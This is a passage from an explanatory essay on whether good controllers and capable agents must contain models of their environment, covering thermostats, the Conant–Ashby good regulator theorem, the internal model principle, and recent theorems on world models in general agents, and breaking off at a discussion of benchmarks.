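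The definition also wrongly implies that the thermostat has a model of the outdoor temperature. To hold the room at 20 degrees with the window closed, the heater has to run for about 20 minutes an hour when it is 10 degrees outdoors and about 30 minutes when it is 5. Someone could therefore work out the outdoor temperature from the heater's electricity meter alone. There is mutual information between the heater's running time and the outdoor temperature because the thermostat keeps the room at a steady temperature, even though no part of the thermostat represents the outdoors. Under this definition, good controllers almost automatically have models of whatever disturbs them, so a designer learns nothing from being told that they do.

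### Knowledge built into the rule

Other critics pointed out that most possible switching rules would be useless. The thermostat's rule works because somebody gathered evidence about rooms and heaters and built the result into the thermostat, much as a person may repeat an action without redoing the reasoning that led her to it years ago. Evolution has done something similar for the controllers in animals' bodies.

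Kennaway replied that how a device came about is separate from how it works. Once the thermostat is installed, it works by means of what the designer put into it, and her reasons for putting it there no longer matter. Inventors have sometimes been wrong about how their own inventions work, so finding out how a device works means examining its mechanism.

The critics do have a point. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner, the same rule turns the cooling on when the room is cold. The rule works only when switching the device on warms the air, so it does reflect one fact about the heater. But the thermostat contains this fact only as an instruction to act. A user of EQUATION, the falling-objects program, can change its term for gravity, but no one can change anything in the thermostat to find out how the room would behave with a heater half as powerful. If a model needs parts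 that relate to one another as the target's parts do, Kennaway is right that the thermostat has nothing that deserves to be called a model. The critics are mostly describing where the rule came from, and the two sides agree about what happens when a thermostat runs.

A model can still improve control. Suppose a party is about to push the room 10 degrees above its target and the house has no cooling. A controller that could predict the party might let the room fall 2 degrees below the target beforehand, so that it later rose only 8 degrees above. If engineers score the controller by adding the squares of these errors, letting the room cool first lowers the total from 0² + 10² = 100 to 2² + 8² = 68. Kennaway thinks such a device would be absurd for an ordinary living room, since a strip of metal that bends with the temperature and a pair of electrical contacts are enough.

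### The Conant–Ashby theorem

Conant and Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), had earlier claimed to prove the opposite in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They said their theorem made model-making compulsory rather than optional. They thought it would reassure engineers who were building a model of an airport's traffic and worried that the work might be wasted. They also applied the theorem to the brain, arguing that if the brain is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, then "it must" model its environment.

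Conant and Ashby's example of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The wind, the light, the hunter's posture and the bird's angle of flight all vary, so to hit the bird he has to take account of these causes of error before he fires. Conant and Ashby call this *cause-controlled* regulation. In *error-controlled* regulation, the error has to occur before the regulator responds. A thermostat is error-controlled, because the room must cool before the heater comes on. They also describe a cow that has both kinds. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when an experimenter blows icy air past the cow, its nerves detect the cold at the skin, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first.

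Conant and Ashby call error control, which a thermostat uses, "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some error always remains. They say they will consider cause control from then on, so the thermostat is not their main case, though they think much of the argument applies to both kinds.

In the theorem, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome. A table gives the outcome for each combination of state and response. The following table is for a room where the regulator can detect the weather.

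| State of the weather | Response: heater | Response: nothing | Response: fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | comfortable | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | comfortable |

A regulator's policy gives the probability of each response in each state. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z). They chose entropy because it also applies to outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

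Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely. The regulator does nothing in mild weather and turns on the fan in hot weather, but in freezing weather it turns on the heater only half the time, at random. The room is comfortable with probability 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 and too cold with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through a case with the same proportions. If the regulator turns on the heater three times out of four in freezing weather, the probabilities become 11/12 and 1/12 and the entropy falls to 0.41 bits. If it always turns on the heater in freezing weather, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero.

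The proof generalises this calculation.

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. Let the overall probabilities of the two outcomes be a and b, with a at least as large as b.
2. Shift a little probability, δ, from the response that leads to the rarer outcome to the one that leads to the commoner outcome. The probabilities become a + δ and b − δ.
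3. The entropy changes at the rate log₂((b − δ)/(a + δ)). This is negative, because b − δ is smaller than a + δ. The change has lowered the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal.
4. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state.
5. It may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, such as nothing and the fan in mild weather. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex, and the simplest optimal regulator picks one response and sticks to it.

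In the simplest optimal regulator, the system's state S fully determines the regulator's response R. Conant and Ashby conclude that the regulator is a model of the system, in the sense that its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

### What the theorem leaves unproved

The "every" in the title overstates the theorem. As Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledge that a regulator with unnecessary randomness can be optimal without being a model. Conant and Ashby's summary also claims that the simplest regulators are *isomorphic* with the system, which would normally mean that their states match one to one. But in the weather example, a regulator that uses the fan on both mild and hot days is optimal and as simple as the theorem requires, even though nobody could tell from its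 response which kind of day it was.

The proof also gives the regulator the state of the system, so the regulator doesn't have to work it out. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) complains that Conant and Ashby describe a problem in which the regulator gets its information from the disturbance, then solve an easier one. A regulator that just returned whatever state it received could count as a model. Wentworth thinks their title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper.

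Their "model" is really a policy. In the weather example, it consists of three instructions: turn on the heater if it's freezing, do nothing if it's mild, and turn on the fan if it's hot. These instructions don't describe how the weather changes or what the heater does to the air. The outcome table contains some of that information, and the person who picked the policy had to use it, but the table doesn't have to be part of the regulator. This is Kennaway's distinction between designer and device.

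The policy can even ignore the system. Imagine a wine cellar so deep that it stays at 12 degrees in all weather as long as nobody turns on the heater or the fan. The simplest optimal regulator does nothing, whatever the weather. Its response is still mathematically a function of the weather, just as y = 5 is a function of x, so the theorem applies to it. *A Straightforward Explanation* concludes that it isn't sensible to call such a regulator a model.

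Low entropy is also a strange standard for success. The same explanation borrows an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a long primer on the theorem. His thermostat almost always brings a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit (about 177 Celsius), and it scores well because the outcome is so predictable. Entropy also ignores the size of an error. A room that spends half its time at 19 degrees Celsius and half at 21 has an entropy of 1 bit. A room that spends nine-tenths of its time at 20 degrees and the rest at 60 has a lower entropy, 0.47 bits, and so counts as better controlled.

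Kennaway raised several of these objections in the comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which is by the same author as the explanation. He added that the set-up has no passage of time and no feedback, because the regulator acts once and never learns the outcome. He thought this put room thermostats, and all of control theory, outside the theorem's scope, and he asked for a practical example within it. The author replied that the set-up was a toy model and that no practical example was likely to satisfy Kennaway. For systems that change continuously, the author pointed to the internal model principle, a later result in control theory. The author still thinks entropy is worth studying, because an agent often has to narrow the range of outcomes before it can achieve a goal. That seems reasonable, but it is a much smaller claim than the one in the 1970 title.

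*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) judges the main theorem correct but trivial. That is a little harsh, since the step from mixed responses to higher entropy does need an argument. But Conant and Ashby's conclusion that the brain forms models doesn't follow from the theorem. A brain could satisfy it just by responding in a fixed way to each situation.

### Behaving as if there were a model

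Real regulators seldom observe the full state of the system. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to a regulator that sees only an observation X, which is an imperfect guide to the state S. The best and simplest regulator bases its response only on P(S|X), the probabilities of the states given the observation. If one weather station's "frost likely" and another's "frost warning" both mean an 80% chance of frost, this regulator responds the same way to both.

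Wentworth had proved a similar result for regulators that maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes. He was unsure whether it held for entropy, because the best response to one observation can then depend on the responses to others. For example, a room that is always comfortable in freezing weather and always too hot in mild weather is perfectly predictable in each kind of weather, but not overall. The generalisation shows that the result holds anyway.

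The regulator doesn't have to calculate the 80%. A device with a short list that pairs both messages with "heater" would do the same thing, and it contains no probabilities. The generalisation describes its result as *behavioural*, not *structural*, meaning that it restricts which responses go with which observations but leaves open how the regulator produces them. Ned Block made much the same point about intelligence with his imaginary machine that looks up whole conversations.

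Virgo and colleagues accept that the model depends partly on the observer's interpretation, and build a theorem on that basis. They call an agent a good regulator if, given a suitable start, it can keep the combined state of itself and its environment inside some "good set" indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment, which change consistently as it acts and receives new information.

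To apply this to the thermostat, suppose that the window is closed, it is 10 degrees outdoors, the thermostat checks the temperature once an hour, and any temperature between 18 and 23 degrees counts as good. The equation for the room then implies that, once the room is in a suitable starting state, its temperature is always between 18.1 and 21 degrees when the heater is on and between 19 and 22.9 when it is off. An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as "believing" that the temperature is in the first range whenever the heater is on, and in the second whenever it is off. The interpretation is consistent because after every check, whether or not the thermostat switches the heater, the range for the heater's current state contains the true temperature. But the observer had to supply the equation, the outdoor temperature and the definition of "good".

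Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the model an observer attributes to a regulator can be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects also counts as a good regulator, but her beliefs change with what she finds out, and the attributed model reflects what she knows about the case. Most interesting systems fall somewhere between the two, and the thermostat is presumably near the doorstop. Conant and Ashby inferred that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion from their theorem.

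A controller's ability to learn doesn't settle whether it needs a model either. Andrew (1967), in *To model or not to model*, compared controllers that improve with experience by forming an explicit model of their environment with controllers that improve without one, and showed that the two kinds may be mathematically equivalent. Suppose two controllers have to warm a tank of water by 6 degrees, and neither starts with information about the heater's strength. Each tries setting 2 and measures a rise of 4 degrees.

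- The model-forming controller records that each unit of the setting adds 2 degrees. It divides 6 by 2 and chooses setting 3.
- The other controller records that each degree it wants takes half a unit of the setting. It multiplies 6 by ½ and also chooses setting 3.

The two controllers will behave identically on every later request, and each stored number is 1 divided by the other, so it is unclear whether only one of them should be credited with a model. An engineer can use the model-forming controller more directly to answer a what-if question, such as how much setting 5 would warm the water, but could get the same answer from the other controller by dividing 5 by ½. In a case this simple, the difference between a model and a policy may be little more than notation. The difference matters more when a controller has to use the same information for many purposes.

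### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth uses this idea to get a stronger theorem. In his version, the regulator first observes X and stores a summary M of it. It then receives Y, which determines its task, and has to choose a response using only M and Y. Because it doesn't have Y when it writes the summary, it has to keep everything from X that might matter for any of the possible tasks.

Suppose a program looks after two buildings whose pipes may freeze overnight. In the morning it gets one of four equally likely instrument readings, and then the instruments switch off. In the evening it learns which building it is responsible for that night. Frozen pipes would cost 10 in either building. Heating prevents them but costs 3 in building A and 6 in building B, so the program should heat whenever 10 times the chance of frost is greater than the cost of heating.

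| Morning reading | Chance of frost | Best choice for building A | Best choice for building B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | off | off |
| 2 | 40% | heat | off |
| 3 | 40% | heat | off |
| 4 | 80% | heat | heat |

If the program were only ever responsible for building A, its summary could be a plain instruction, "heat" or "off". That isn't enough when the building could be A or B, because after readings 2 and 3 the right choice is "heat" for A and "off" for B. The summary needs exactly one value for each probability of frost, because the best choice for A differs between 10% and 40%, and the best choice for B differs between 40% and 80%. Readings 2 and 3 can share a value because they imply the same probability. This is the smallest adequate summary, and it takes 1.5 bits on average, while the full reading takes 2.

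Wentworth's proof has the same structure. If two observations imply the same probabilities for the states of the system, the same strategy is best after both, so the smallest summary treats them alike. If they imply different probabilities, some task has a different best response to each, so the summary must distinguish them. The summary therefore matches the probabilities P(S|X) one to one. The theorem depends on four conditions.

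- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, judged by expected utility.
- Information arrives at different times, and the regulator has to store some of it until it makes its decision.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The set of possible tasks is rich enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, the best response differs in at least one task.

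Each condition matters. If the program could read the instruments again in the evening, it would not need to store anything. If memory were unlimited, it could keep the raw reading and never merge readings 2 and 3. Perfect decision-making is probably the hardest condition for a real system to meet. Suppose that building B comes up on only one night in a thousand and the program confuses a 40% chance with an 80% chance, leaving B unheated after both. It loses an average of 0.0005 a night through this mistake, and few training procedures would eliminate an error that small.

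One reader took Wentworth's post to support the claim that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. The theorem makes this more plausible for networks that must use what they remember in many different ways. But engineers don't train networks to a perfect optimum, and they seldom force them to use the least possible memory. Later theorems about agents that pursue many goals develop a similar idea under different assumptions.

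Even when all four conditions hold, the theorem requires fairly little of the summary. The program could write "green" for 10%, "amber" for 40% and "red" for 80%, using a table with four entries to convert the readings into colours. The summary would distinguish the right probabilities without containing anything about how pipes freeze or what heating does to them. It is a model of the state the system is probably in, and a designer who wanted the program to answer what-if questions would have to add the dependence relations. The theorem is still an advance on the 1970 one, because it restricts what the regulator must contain as well as what it does.

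### The law of requisite variety

People sometimes confuse the Conant–Ashby theorem with an older result, the *law of requisite variety*, which Ashby published in 1956. "Variety" here means the number of different states or actions that something has available. Ashby imagined a game in which one player chooses a disturbance, a regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. He assumed that if the regulator always makes the same response, different disturbances always produce different outcomes. Under that assumption,

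number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Two disturbances can lead to the same outcome only if the regulator responds to them differently. So with two responses available, at most two disturbances can share an outcome.

Suppose the outdoor temperature can be 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees, and a heater with two settings adds either nothing or 5 degrees. Whatever the controller does, the room will have at least 4 ÷ 2 = 2 different temperatures. It achieves this minimum if it adds 5 degrees when the outdoor temperature is 5 or 15 and nothing when it is 10 or 20, which makes the room either 10 or 20 degrees. To keep the room always at 20 degrees, the heater needs four settings, adding 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees.

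The law limits what a controller can achieve with the responses it has, but it doesn't require a model. An electrician could connect the four settings to an outdoor thermometer with four switches, and this would control the room perfectly. If he connected the switches in the wrong order, the controller would have just as much variety and would fail. Having enough responses is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A model also can't make up for too few responses. If it was 5 degrees outdoors and the heater could add only 5 degrees, even a detailed simulation of the house would not help the controller hold the room at 20 degrees.

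People can also easily overlook the law's assumption that, under the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. In the deep wine cellar, the outcome is the same in any weather, even without a response, so one response is enough for any number of disturbances.

An ordinary thermostat gets enough variety from a heater that is only ever on or off by switching it repeatedly, because the room averages out the heat. If the thermostat chooses between on and off every ten minutes, the heater can run for zero to six of the ten-minute periods in an hour, which gives seven different amounts of heat. The thermostat arrives at roughly the amount the weather requires by checking the temperature before each choice, without containing a list of the amounts or calculating which one is needed.

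## What robust control and many goals require a system to represent

On a long hill, Kennaway's cruise control leaves a small gap between the set speed and the actual speed unless it also adds up past errors. *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) argues that a controller must contain something like this running sum to close the gap exactly and keep it closed when the car itself changes.

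### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Let x be how far the car's speed is above the set speed, in metres per second. Suppose that on a long downhill stretch x changes at the rate

x′ = −x + u + d

Here −x is the extra drag at higher speed, u is the controller's adjustment to the engine's push, and d is the push from the hill, which is 1. These numbers are illustrative. If the controller does nothing, the car speeds up until the drag balances the hill, at x = 1. The table compares this case with four controllers. In the last one, z is the running total of past errors. Engineers call this total the *integral* of x, and they call the part that computes it an *integrator*.

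| Controller | Final error when d = 1 | Final error on a steeper hill, d = 1.2 | Final error when d = 1 and the engine responds 10% more strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, u = 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Fixed correction, u = −1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Proportional, u = −9x | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Stronger proportional, u = −99x | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Proportional plus integral, u = −9x − z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

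The rule u = −9x can't bring the error to zero, because at x = 0 it would make no change to the throttle and nothing would counteract the hill. The error settles at x = 0.1, where −x − 9x + 1 = 0. A stronger response shrinks the error without removing it, and also makes the throttle jump with every small fluctuation in the speedometer reading. The fixed correction is right only for this car on this hill.

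With the integrator, z rises while the car is too fast and falls while it is too slow, so z can stop changing only when x = 0. At that point z alone has to cancel the effect of the hill, so it settles at 1, the size of the disturbance.

One integrator is enough only for a constant push. If the hill gets steeper, so that d rises by 1 every second, z must also rise by 1 every second to keep up. Since z rises at the rate x, the car stays 1 metre per second too fast. A second integrator, which adds up the first one's total, removes this error. If the road rises and falls in regular waves, the controller needs an oscillator with the same period. In each case, the controller needs a part that could produce the disturbance's pattern by itself.

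Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, explains why this holds for a very wide class of systems. He assumes *error feedback*, which means that outside influences reach the controller only through the error. He also assumes that the whole system settles down and that the controller's state reflects what the disturbance is doing. The argument then goes roughly like this:

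1. If control is perfect, the error is zero and stays zero.
2. The controller therefore gets no further news of the disturbance.
3. It must still go on producing the signal that cancels the disturbance.
4. So the controller, running by itself, must go through a faithful copy of the disturbance's changes.

Wonham compares this to the riverboat pilot who taught the young Mark Twain to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one in front of him. He also argues that control needs error feedback to stay perfect when the system being controlled changes. The fixed correction has no feedback, so it fails when the engine changes.

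The principle needs some condition of this sort because, as Sontag points out in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, a system whose output is zero whatever happens outside contains nothing that could generate the outside signals. The deep wine cellar that stays at 12 degrees in all weather is an example. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) adds that the usual condition may be too strong for a controller that only has to resist disturbances, not follow a target.

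*The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (Paunonen and Pohjolainen, 2014) states that a feedback controller that keeps the system stable achieves exact and robust control if and only if it contains a part that can reproduce the behaviour of the outside signals. Engineers can therefore design such a controller in two steps, first building in that part and then making the whole system stable.

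### What the integrator is a model of

Wonham says the controller contains a model of its "outside world", meaning the source of the signals, not the plant. In the example, the push from the hill is constant, so it obeys the equation d′ = 0. Once the error is zero, the running total stops changing too, so it obeys z′ = 0. The two equations have the same form, and in that sense the integrator is a model of a constant push.

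z measures how far the controller has to ease off, which depends on both the hill and the engine, so it isn't an estimate of the hill alone. With the stronger engine, z settles at 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91, although the hill hasn't changed. A tailwind with the same push as the hill would lead to the same value.

This model is very limited, but it is more than the thermostat has. A quantity inside the controller corresponds to something outside, and the control depends on it. If an engineer disconnects the integrator, the error goes back to 0.1. She can also find the integrator in the circuit and knows how to build one, so it meets all three conditions for a property that can guide a design. But the model contains no dependence relation that anyone could vary, so a driver can't use z to work out how the car would take the hill with four passengers. And an engineer who can accept an error of 0.1 doesn't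 need an integrator, because the principle concerns only exact cancellation. Wonham says that it crudely represents a "primitive" intelligence, and he leaves learning as an open question.

### Adapting to many changes of environment

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved related results about agents that learn. In the earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that can cope with many different changes to their environment. An agent's *regret* is how much worse it does on average than the best possible policy. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data.

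The proof works by finding changes at which the agent's decision flips, which can reveal a cause. Suppose a doctor predicts whether a patient will have a fever tonight. She wants to be right as often as possible, so she predicts a fever whenever she should think it more likely than not. We don't know what she knows, but we can ask for her prediction about a patient picked at random from various wards. The numbers are again illustrative.

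1. In some wards, a share of the patients has taken a drug that always prevents fever. As we increase the share, she switches from "fever" to "no fever" at one-sixth. At the switch the chance of fever must be one-half, so 5/6 of the chance without the drug is 1/2, and that chance is 0.6.
2. In other wards, a share of the patients has taken an antibiotic that clears a certain infection. Here she switches at one-quarter. If q is the chance of fever after the antibiotic, then 3/4 × 0.6 + 1/4 × q = 1/2, so q is 0.2.

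The doctor's predictions imply that clearing the infection cuts the chance of fever from 60% to 20%. If the infection and the fever occurred together only because another illness caused both, a good doctor would predict the same chance of fever with or without the antibiotic. So her choices provide information about what causes what that records of past patients alone often can't.

Richens and Everitt extend this idea to the whole network of causes behind whatever the agent is trying to achieve. For almost all environments, perfect decisions determine the network exactly. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered network may miss some weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate enough causal model can find low-regret decisions after any such change.

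The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed. This strengthens the result, because an agent that has to find out needs at least as much knowledge. Its other assumptions limit where it applies. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, in any mixture, and no real doctor is that adaptable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal network, but they don't say how much.

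The agent's decision also must not affect the outcome through the environment. Predicting a fever meets this requirement, but prescribing a treatment doesn't. The researchers who proved the result thought this restriction mainly simplified the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that claims in its title that the result holds "even under mediation", meaning without this restriction.

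### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. He thought all intelligent behaviour could emerge from robots that keep sensing and reacting, without any explicit representation of their surroundings. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept that many capable agents have since learned without an explicit model, but argue that any agent able to pursue enough different goals has learned an implicit model.

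Richens and colleagues consider environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives the example of a corridor with five positions, where an attempt to move left or right sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of approximate values for all these *transition probabilities*.

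A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. A maintenance robot's goal, for example, may be either to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent is competent to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

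Suppose that an attempt to move right from the middle of the corridor works 70% of the time, but a researcher who wants to know this can only question the agent. She picks a number k and gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- move left first, then try moving right from the middle ten times and succeed *at most* k times;
- move right first, then try moving right from the middle ten times and succeed *more than* k times.

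The agent's opening move is in effect a bet, placed before any of the ten attempts. When k is 6, the chance of at most 6 successes is 35%, so a perfect agent bets on more than 6. When k is 7, the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so it bets on at most 7. The switch at 7 gives the estimate (7 − ½) ÷ 10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The researcher can fill in the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome, and she only needs to see the opening moves.

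A less careful agent switches less precisely. If its failure rate is 0.5, it may take a bet that is only half as likely to succeed as the better one, so in the version with ten attempts it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. The estimate could then be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75. In general,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt involves two sub-goals and the opening move adds one. For P = 0.7, the bound is then 0.14 for a perfect agent and 0.20 for one that fails half the time. With 100 attempts the perfect agent's bound falls to 0.05. Since depth can make up for failures, even an unreliable agent must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

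The bound is much less informative about rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a collision, an agent that treats collisions as impossible will still place every bet about 100 attempts correctly. A designer may care more about that collision than about anything else in the model.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals built from 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, so the procedure seems to work even on agents that are good only on average.

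However, these agents had an explicit world model to learn and plan with. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can use an agent's choices alone to extract a model already known to be there. It provides no evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model learns a world model, so that claim rests on the theorem. A test on such an agent would have been more informative.

Richens and colleagues hope people could use extracted models to check the plans of AI systems they can't interpret. The procedure would need to become far more efficient, because an environment with 5 actions and a million states has 5 trillion transition probabilities. Someone would also have to list the states before the procedure could begin.

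### Short-sighted agents and Brooks's robots

An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need a world model. Suppose moving right gets it through a door 70% of the time and moving left 10%. It should go right, and it should still go right if the figures were 90% and 30%, so it only needs to know which action is better. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. If every action has the same effect, every choice is perfect, whatever the probabilities are.

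This exemption covers much of what a simple reactive robot does. If the robot has one fixed task and can correct its course as it goes, it can look at the world again instead of remembering or predicting it. Looking again doesn't help with the researcher's bets, because the agent has to commit before the attempts happen. An agent that bets well must already have the odds built in somehow. Brooks's proposal is therefore safest for tasks where a robot never has to commit early, but he meant it to cover all intelligent behaviour.

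Even for general agents, the theorem doesn't contradict everything Brooks claimed. He denied that explicit representations are needed, and the theorem implies only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents and that this removes a key motivation for training them without models. The theorem does imply that general agents can't avoid learning this information. But engineers might still find it easier to train an agent on many tasks and let it pick up the information than to design a model for it to fill in.

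### Weaker assumptions and their price

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state. Cifuentes extends it to agents that randomise and finds that they too must learn about their environment, although the recovered model is less accurate and the failure rate must be below one-half. He also shows that the result requires competence only at goals that combine two alternatives, which are still numerous but far fewer than all the goals of a given depth.

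Competence at every goal is also hard to achieve, as the experiment showed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces this requirement with low average regret. Suppose one side of a bet succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse side in a share w of cases has a regret of (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 × w, or 0.75w, as a fraction of the best possible success rate. If its regret on these bets is 3%, it is wrong in 4% of them. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent with the same regret can be wrong about three-quarters of the time. Good average performance therefore shows what an agent has learned mainly where one side of the bet is clearly better.

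The problem is harder when an agent sees only part of the state. Different hidden processes can lead to the same observations on every goal up to a given depth, so the agent's choices may not reveal which process is at work. But Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must keep apart past experiences that imply clearly different odds on the bets in the test. This result resembles Wentworth's about the program that guards two buildings against frost, but it doesn't require perfect decisions. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

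The recovered probabilities can also fail to determine what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Suppose a robot has just tried to move right and failed, and we want to know whether it would have moved if it had tried left. If a single random fault blocks both directions half the time, the robot would certainly have failed to move left. If two independent faults each block one direction half the time, it would have had an even chance of moving. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, since each direction works half the time. Nayebi proves that even exact transition probabilities can't in general settle such questions about a particular past event. They do give the probability that the robot would move if it tried left next time.

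Transition probabilities can also leave the direction of causation open. Richens and colleagues point out that if two features of a state change together, such as an infection and a fever, the probabilities are almost always compatible with either one causing the other. The doctor's predictions settled the direction only because she could adapt to wards where someone had intervened. Coping with changed environments therefore requires more knowledge of causes than pursuing many goals in one environment does.

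### Beliefs that an observer supplies

In the main theorem of Virgo and colleagues, an agent regulates successfully if and only if an observer can attribute suitable beliefs to it. The theorem applies to short-sighted agents too, and even to a doorstop, because the observer supplies the beliefs, as with the thermostat. The regulating set is the set of good states that the system never leaves once it is inside, and Virgo and colleagues call the beliefs this set "in disguise". The beliefs therefore redescribe the agent's success and don't further restrict how it works.

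One cruise control may keep both a small car and a loaded van close to the set speed. An observer can interpret it as modeling the car or, equally well, the van, and Virgo and colleagues accept that nothing in the device makes either interpretation correct. In the corridor example, however, a perfect agent has to bet differently if moving right works 70% of the time in one corridor and 40% in another. The researcher can therefore tell from the bets which corridor the agent has learned about, without choosing the answer herself. This is a good reason to take a model recovered from bets more seriously than beliefs attributed by an observer.

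### Recovering a model, storing one and understanding

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. The theorem about many goals supports this broad use of the term. It shows that someone with access to an agent's choices can recover a model from them, but not that the agent stores a model in a form it could use for planning.

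An agent could choose its actions from a lookup table. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. For bets on ten attempts there are ten useful values of k, so a table of 20,000 entries could list the right opening move for every bet. Another 400 entries could give the best direction from each state to each of the others. An agent that just followed this table would do as well as possible on every one of these bets, which is all the proof requires. A researcher could recover rough values for all 2,000 probabilities, but no entry in the table is a probability, and the agent couldn't use the table to work out where it was likely to be after three moves.

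Such a table soon becomes impossibly large if the agent has to pursue every goal of great depth. As with Block's conversation machine, the agent's success would then be evidence that it uses something more compact. This could plausibly be a stored set of transition probabilities, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows. The internal model principle does require something of the controller's own workings, but a single running total can be enough to meet that requirement. Someone would have to examine a learned agent's internals to find out what it uses.

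Whether such an agent understands its environment depends on the account of understanding. Someone with an ability-based account might credit the agent with understanding because it copes with so many changes or goals, without needing a theorem about models. A model-based account requires a structure that guides what the agent does, and the lookup table has no such structure. In a passage headed "No competence without understanding", Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control always involves understanding, but they put the word in quotation marks and define it there as having learned a causal model. Their conclusion follows from their theorem on that definition, but it would need more argument on most of the philosophers' accounts.

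In the same passage, Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately but, according to research they cite, has not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. They suggest that people could extract an interpretable causal model from any controller that is capable and robust enough. If that worked, people who read the model might come to understand the system being controlled, even if the controller did not. For example, anyone who has worked through the doctor's predictions knows that clearing the infection cuts the chance of a fever from 60% to 20%, but the doctor may only have memorised a chart of the wards for which to answer "fever".

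## Testing for understanding through behaviour

People usually test whether an AI system understands something by asking it questions. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score measures only how the system did on that set, so anyone who concludes from it that the system understands physics, or can program, is inferring how it would do on questions outside the benchmark.

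### From a score to an ability

Part of this inference is safe, because a score on questions picked at random from a large pool is a good guide to how the system would do on the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a model with 95% on one random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another. But people rarely care about exam questions for their own sake. A hospital wants to know how the system will do with its patients, who aren't in the pool. When a program classifies X-rays well, researchers expect it to do well on similar X-rays but don't credit it with understanding vision, though they tend to credit language models with understanding more readily.

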